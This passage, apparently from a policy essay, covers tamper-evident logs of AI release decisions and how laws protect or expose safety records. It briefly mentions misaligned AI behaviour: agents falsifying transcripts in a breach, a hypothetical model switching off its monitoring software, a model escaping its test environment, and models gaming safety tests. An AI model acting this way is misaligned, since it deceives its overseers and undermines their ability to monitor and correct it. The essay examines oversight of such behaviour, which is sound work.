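An edit can easily go undetected with the toy function, because changing 2 failures to 99 also gives 84. A real function such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

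If the final hash matches the regulator's copy, the entries existed when the regulator received that copy, and neither their content nor their order has changed since. The company could have altered them earlier, so it should send hashes often. If it sends one every day, a manager has at most a day to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

A matching hash doesn't prove that an entry was true. If OpenAI had kept a hash chain of the transcripts its agents falsified in the Hugging Face breach, the chain would have preserved the false versions. A hash chain also doesn't establish who wrote an entry, which requires a digital signature.

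The chain also cannot show that the company recorded everything. If the manager had kept the engineer's request out of the log from the start, the other three entries would have produced a final hash of 96. The regulator would have accepted that value, and every later check would have succeeded. Brundage and colleagues identify a similar problem with incident sharing. Developers have an incentive to report mainly good news, and the incidents they share cannot show that there were no others.

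Regulators and companies can make omissions harder to hide. A regulator can require a decision record for every public release and would notice if one were missing. The company could also give each employee who submits an objection a signed receipt containing a hash of her text. If the objection was later missing from the log, she could produce the text and the receipt to prove she had submitted it.

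Embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer to examine its safety practices, might notice other gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit them. Anthropic promises them access comparable to an employee's and has named the consultancy Accenture as its first, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator who attended the release review could check that the record included every objection made there. But Anthropic pays Accenture, the two already do business together, and the developers still have considerable control over what evaluators see.

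### Whether people would speak less freely

People may object less often if they know somebody will read their objections later. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to prepare the minutes, and members generally believed the tapes were then erased. In 1993 it emerged that transcripts had survived, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years.

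*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) analysed the language of the meetings and found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly and discussed more data, but took less part in open debate. By the paper's measure of members' influence, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from less open debate.

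This suggests that recording does suppress some dissent. The size of the effect at an AI company is less clear. It could be smaller, because a decision record might reach only a regulator, whereas the central bankers expected the public to read their words. It could also be larger, because a company can dismiss its engineers and a customer who sues can quote them in court.

A sensible compromise would be to record each person's position at the time of the decision, but not the discussion before it. Staff could then test half-formed ideas without creating evidence. An investigator would lose the arguments that changed people's minds, but would still know who had opposed the release at the end and why. Legal protection for the record might also encourage frankness, but it could keep the record from people the model had harmed.

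Keeping fewer records does not guarantee frankness either. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The people in charge can more easily avoid hearing objections that nobody has to write down.

### Paperwork that defends the company

The same research is also a warning against relying on documents, since the nuclear operators had formal procedures. An even clearer example is the British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed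 the fire hazard that probably caused the crash.

The Nimrod case is good evidence that a safety case can fail to make a system safe. It also supports keeping the records, even when the work behind them was poor, because Haddon-Cave could work out from the safety case what its writers had left undone.

AI developers may be especially prone to this problem because they know less about how to measure their risks. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and a model may simply have learned to do well on the tests. A threshold such as 1 failure in 1,000 could therefore look more scientific than it is.

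The company can reduce this risk by recording why it thinks a test is informative and what result would change its mind. In the example, someone could later check the claim that "the second monitor caught both failures", but an investigator would learn almost nothing from "We are confident in our layered safeguards." Length is also a poor measure of quality, because a single objection is easy to overlook in a long document. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases and expects a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

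### Security and cost

An archive of safety decisions would be valuable to thieves because it would collect a developer's known weaknesses in one place, and some test reports could help someone build a weapon. A decision record can avoid much of this danger if it identifies a sensitive report by its number and hash, while the report stays in more restricted storage. The regulator needs only the latest hash to detect changes, and nobody can work out the contents of a long document from its hash.

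The company can also build the chain from the hashes of its entries instead of their full text. It could then show a court the 10 February entry and the hashes of the others, and the court could verify the whole chain without reading the rest. The archive, like the evidence from the Hugging Face breach, must be out of reach of the company's own AI agents.

The log would cost almost nothing to store. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes for 10,000 entries would take up 320 kilobytes. Staff time would cost more. If a company recorded 100 decisions a year, and each took five people two hours, it would spend 1,000 staff hours, about half of one employee's working year. That is a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

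Full safety cases are much more expensive, mainly because the company has to gather the evidence and may have to wait for it. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that documentation may add time and cost to aviation software development, but argue that regulatory certainty and public trust make up for it. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear sector suggesting that good governance records can reduce a company's exposure to liability and help it get insurance. Whether AI developers would benefit as much is uncertain, since insurers have far less experience with frontier models than with reactors.

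OpenAI reports that preparing safety cases and demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training slows its releases, and it accepts this delay in exchange for greater confidence in its models. A competitor that skips this work can release sooner, so a company that voluntarily keeps thorough records may lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal record-keeping duty on all large developers would remove most of that disadvantage.

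## Protecting safety records from lawsuits and public disclosure

A developer that writes down an engineer's objection creates evidence that a journalist, a competitor or an injured customer may later want to see. Lawmakers could make companies less reluctant to write such things down by protecting the records. A law can give any of four protections without giving the others:

- from public-records requests, so that officials who hold a record need not show it to the public
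- from discovery, so that an opponent in a lawsuit cannot make the company hand it over
- from use as evidence, so that a court may not consider it even if the opponent has a copy
- from use by a regulator to punish, so that an official may read it but may not base a fine on it

### What the AI laws protect

The three American state laws protect records only from public-records requests.

| Law | Public-records requests | Discovery | Use as evidence | Use to punish |
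|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk, staff reports of danger | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers that officials hold | No | No | No |
| Article 78 of the EU AI Act | Officials must keep confidential information secret | Not for the company's own copy | No | No |

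California's constitution requires the legislature to justify any limit on public access to official documents. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the legislature found that public disclosure of these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Two of the exemptions appear to cite the wrong section. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act exempts reports on internal-use risk "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The enacted Illinois law, published by the Illinois General Assembly, exempts staff reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read both exemptions as the legislatures intended, but a journalist could challenge that reading in court.

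An exemption also applies only to agencies subject to the state's public-records law. California officials may send an incident report to the federal government, whose copy then falls under the Freedom of Information Act. That act has its own exemption for confidential business information, which would probably keep the report secret.

None of these exemptions stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy. Suppose the damage that the invented company's model caused on 1 June 2029 was a critical safety incident, and the company reported it to California on 10 June. The state would not release the report to a journalist who asked for it. But the customer who sues in 2031 can request it from the company in discovery, and the company cannot refuse by citing a rule about what state agencies must publish. All three acts expressly leave existing rights and remedies unchanged. The New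 York and Illinois acts do not let private parties sue over violations, but the customer can still sue for negligence and use the report as evidence.

The report could hurt the company with regulators too. If it revealed that the monitoring software had failed before release, and the company's framework promised to investigate every such failure, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for violating the framework. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not violations of the framework.

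Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials who apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the Act directs sensitive information to smaller audiences who must keep it confidential. This makes it easier for the AI Office to request a lot of information, though according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), trade-secrecy claims can make enforcement harder. The Commission may still use the information it receives when deciding on a fine.

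Article 78 also leaves an injured person's rights against the company intact. Most European countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive narrows the difference. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

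### What happens when lawyers run the investigation

American companies often put lawyers in charge of an investigation, hoping that two older doctrines will protect its results. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees tell their company's lawyers, but confirmed that it does not protect the underlying facts. The engineer's chat message to her colleagues was not a request for legal advice, so it was never privileged. If a lawyer interviewed her later, the notes might be privileged, but the customer's lawyer could still question her under oath about what she had seen.

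The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party or its representative prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A court can still order the party to disclose the factual parts if the opponent has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the information.

A dispute over a data breach at the American bank Capital One shows how easily a safety investigation can fall outside work-product protection. The breach, in March 2019, affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020) notes that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company it first hired in 2015 so that it "could quickly respond to a cybersecurity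 incident".

Capital One confirmed the breach on 19 July 2019 and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On 24 July the bank, the law firm and the cybersecurity company Mandiant signed a new agreement. Mandiant would do the same work as before, but would take instructions from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. Customers who sued the bank demanded the report. On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June.

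In *In re Capital One* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote its report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had been going to sue. The court found that a lawsuit was a real likelihood, but Capital One had to prove that the report would otherwise have been substantially different, and it failed. The bank's old and new agreements with Mandiant covered identical services. The bank first paid from money set aside as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal costs. The report went to the board, financial regulators, the outside auditor and about 50 employees who were not lawyers.

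Capital One objected that companies would have to choose between hiring investigators who knew their systems and keeping the report legally protected. The court replied that they could use different investigators, a different scope of work or separate teams. It ruled only on work-product protection, not on whether attorney-client privilege could have protected the report.

Developers would face the same problem with many safety records. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents. If the invented company's framework promised a written report on the cause of each incident, the company would have to write one whether or not anyone sued, so it would probably lose the same argument that Capital One lost. A release decision record would be even harder to protect, because the company would write it before any damage occurred.

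Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that companies consider whether they need a report at all, and limit who outside the legal department sees it. This is reasonable advice for winning privilege disputes but a poor way to prevent accidents, because the engineers who could fix the fault may never read the analysis. It would be better to run two investigations. Engineers would write an ordinary report, which an opponent in a lawsuit could get, and a separate team would help the lawyers assess the company's legal position.

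The company also risks losing attorney-client privilege if it shares a privileged document with a regulator. Most federal appeals courts have rejected the idea that a company can waive the privilege for the government and keep it against everyone else. The company may therefore give the regulator a less detailed account than the one its lawyers have.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

For a time, some courts protected honest internal criticism even when no lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate sued over her death and asked for the minutes of staff meetings at which doctors had reviewed the hospital's care. A federal court in Washington refused, reasoning that doctors would not criticise one another's work constructively if their words could be used in a malpractice suit. It allowed for disclosure in cases of exceptional necessity.

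Other courts extended this reasoning to employers that had reviewed their own hiring practices, and lawyers began to speak of a "self-critical analysis" privilege. Many courts then rejected or limited it. The most relevant case for AI developers is *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews before an accident. Companies have good reasons to carry out those reviews anyway, including avoiding lawsuits.

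In 1990 the Supreme Court refused a similar privilege to a university that wanted to keep its academic peer reviews secret, partly because Congress had considered the matter and not provided one. A California appeals court rejected the self-critical analysis privilege in 1996 because only the legislature can create privileges under state law. A developer in California would therefore be unwise to promise its engineers that their criticism will stay confidential.

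The reasoning in *Dowling* is persuasive about whether a company will hold a safety review, but less persuasive about what people will write in the minutes, because a company can satisfy its insurers and managers with a review that records no disagreement.

### The patient-safety model

Congress created a privilege for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can analyse its mistakes and near misses inside a protected system and send the results to a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects such reports and advises hospitals. The law calls this material "patient safety work product". With narrow exceptions, an opponent cannot get it in discovery or use it as evidence, the public cannot get it through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators cannot use it to discipline a doctor. Courts can order disclosure in some criminal cases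 after a judge examines the material privately.

Two limits on the privilege matter more than those exceptions. It does not cover original records, such as a patient's chart, or information that exists separately from the protected system. It also does not relieve a hospital of record-keeping duties under other laws. If a nurse notes a wrong dose in the chart and a safety team later discusses why it happened, the family's lawyer can get the note but not the discussion.

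Hospitals have disputed whether the privilege covers reports that state law requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not claim the privilege for an incident report that state rules required, even though the hospital had put the report into its protected system. Florida's highest court reached a similar result in 2017. Under federal guidance from 2016, a record is likewise not patient safety work product if the hospital made it to meet an outside obligation.

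Without that rule, a hospital could keep a mandatory record from inspectors and patients by filing it in a different system. But if a legislature adopted the patient-safety model for AI and also required developers to write decision records with dissents, the privilege would not cover those records unless the legislature wrote an express exception. Without one, the privilege would protect only the analysis that developers chose to do beyond their legal duties, so it would cover less as the legislature required more records.

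### Voluntary reports and accident reports in aviation

American aviation law deals separately with pilots who report their own mistakes and officials who investigate crashes.

Pilots, controllers and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing the information. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive a penalty such as a suspension for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, if the violation was not deliberate and the pilot had committed none in the previous five years. The FAA can still use its other evidence to record the violation.

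Airlines also run their own voluntary reporting programmes with the FAA's approval. Federal law bars the FAA from publishing safety information that airlines volunteer if the agency finds that publication would discourage them from sharing it. Like the public-records exemptions for AI, this law restricts the agency but does not protect the company's own copies in lawsuits. After a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and killed 49 people, the families asked the airline for its pilots' voluntary reports. In 2008 a federal court found that no privilege protected the reports, because Congress had not extended the restriction on the FAA to the airline's copies.

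The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to find their causes, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board interprets this to cover only its analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause. Its investigators' factual reports, which include measurements, photographs and maintenance histories, are admissible. Victims' families can use these facts but have to find their own expert to explain them. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and relevant records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Cockpit voice recordings have stronger protection, and a court must examine one privately before deciding whether the parties need it for a fair trial.

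Here is how these two models would treat the invented company's records if the customer asked for them:

| Record | Patient-safety model | Accident-investigation model |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report that the law requires | Customer can get it | Customer can get it |
| Engineer's warning in the staff chat | Customer can get it if it survives | Customer can get it if it survives |
| The same warning, made only inside a protected reporting system | Customer cannot get it | Customer can get it |
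| Company's own analysis after the damage, made for an outside safety organisation | Customer cannot get it | Customer can get it |
| A public investigator's conclusion about the cause | The model has no such investigator | Customer can read it but not use it as evidence |

### Whether protection increased reporting

In 2001, Denmark's parliament passed a law that let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety, records that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty.

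In 1975, the FAA in the United States tried to collect pilots' reports itself. It soon concluded that people would be more willing to report to an agency that could not suspend their licences, and NASA took over in 1976. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. This suggests that a promise of immunity works better when someone other than the enforcer receives the reports, but the number of reports does not show how many people would have reported without the promise.

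The evidence from hospitals is weaker. In 2019, the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with a patient safety organization. Almost all of those hospitals found this valuable, but some were unsure how far the legal protections reached. The survey did not compare how often staff reported mistakes before and after the law, and hospitals that join voluntarily probably already take reporting seriously.

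These programmes protected people who might lose a licence or a job. An AI developer faces lawsuits, fines and bad publicity, and a privilege that belongs to the company does little for an engineer who fears retaliation from her employer. The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois address her problem more directly by forbidding retaliation against some safety staff.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

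Where no privilege applies, a court can make a company keep records it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The publishers in the case argued that some users had got ChatGPT to reproduce articles and might then have deleted the conversations. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including logs that users had asked it to delete or that privacy law might require it to delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who used OpenAI's API, but not customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy promises to people with no connection to the lawsuit. In June, District Judge Sidney Stein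 left the order in place.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under an agreement Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving those of accounts the publishers had identified.

The parties then disputed who could read the logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. He concluded that removing those details and the court's restrictions on who could see the material gave users enough protection.

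This was a copyright case, but a court could use the same power to preserve safety evidence such as the engineer's chat message. The order also shows a drawback of relying on lawsuits to preserve evidence. OpenAI had to keep an enormous number of private conversations because nobody had decided in advance which ones mattered. A statute that required developers to keep a few specified kinds of safety records would intrude far less on users' privacy.

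A judge can issue a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a document but bars them from publishing it. Capital One had to hand over the Mandiant report under such an order. If a developer mainly fears that thieves or competitors will see its test results, a protective order solves much of the problem without a privilege that would hide the results from the injured customer. It does not help a developer that mainly fears losing the case.

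### Whether AI safety records should have a shield

The case for legal protection is strongest for records that would not exist without it. An injured customer loses nothing if the law withholds a document that nobody would have written otherwise, while the company and perhaps a regulator gain a chance to fix the problem it describes. Evidence from central bankers suggests that people do hold back when they expect an audience.

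A legal shield for safety records also hides records that people would have written without it. Suppose engineers at a company have 100 serious objections in a year and write down 40 of them under present law, but would write down 70 with a shield. The company's safety team would learn of 30 more problems, but customers would lose access to the original 40. If the shield raised the number only from 40 to 45, the public would lose more than it gained. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI developer.

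A legislature can also increase the number of recorded objections by requiring companies to document them. American financial auditors must keep evidence of serious disagreements, even though no general privilege protects it, and medical device makers must now show inspectors their internal audit reports. Such a duty cannot guarantee that people will write frankly, but it puts pressure on the company without depriving people the company harms of evidence.

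Anonymity is also harder to preserve in AI. NASA can disguise one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the largest models. Most people in the industry would quickly identify the developer from a report that an unreleased model had broken out of its test environment.

Most proposals for AI so far would protect developers from liability without creating a new privilege for their internal records. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill of June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, provided that the developer published a model card and the specification governing the model's behaviour. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for damage. Neither bill would give engineers much reason to write down their doubts.

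The August 2026 plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closer to the rule for pilots because it protects truthful disclosures and good-faith corrections. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Protection from punishment makes most sense for the voluntary reports, since a company that must report an incident already risks a fine for staying silent.

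One compromise is to protect analysis but not facts, as the law does for the NTSB's reports. This works in aviation because the board writes its analysis after the crash, so hiding it from a jury conceals nothing about what the airline knew beforehand. It works less well for a decision to release a model, because the company's analysis comes before the release. A jury could hear the fact that "the model switched off the monitoring software twice" but not the opinion that "we should wait 30 days." Protecting all analysis would therefore hide the evidence a customer needs to show that the company heard that opinion and released the model anyway.

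The better dividing line is the date of the harm. A law could keep a company's post-incident analysis out of evidence while leaving everything from before the incident open to discovery. Federal evidence law already has a similar rule for repairs. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because companies might hesitate to fix things if the repair could count against them in court. Extending this rule to honest analysis would be a small step. It would not encourage frankness before a release, but a duty to record dissent could.

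Another design protects only what a developer files with a regulator. The state would hold a dated copy that the company could not later delete or rewrite. But a company might file every embarrassing document it had to keep it out of lawsuits. To prevent this, the law would have to protect only the filed copy and leave the original open to discovery, as the patient-safety law leaves a patient's chart.

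That condition makes the shield narrow. Suppose the engineer sent her warning to the regulator on 10 February 2028 and also posted it in the staff chat. The customer could demand the chat message but not the filing, and the chat message would disappear on 10 May. Unless the law also required the company to keep the original, the shield would then cover the only surviving copy. To protect filings without helping companies hide evidence, a legislature would have to let a court open the filed copy whenever the company had deleted the original.
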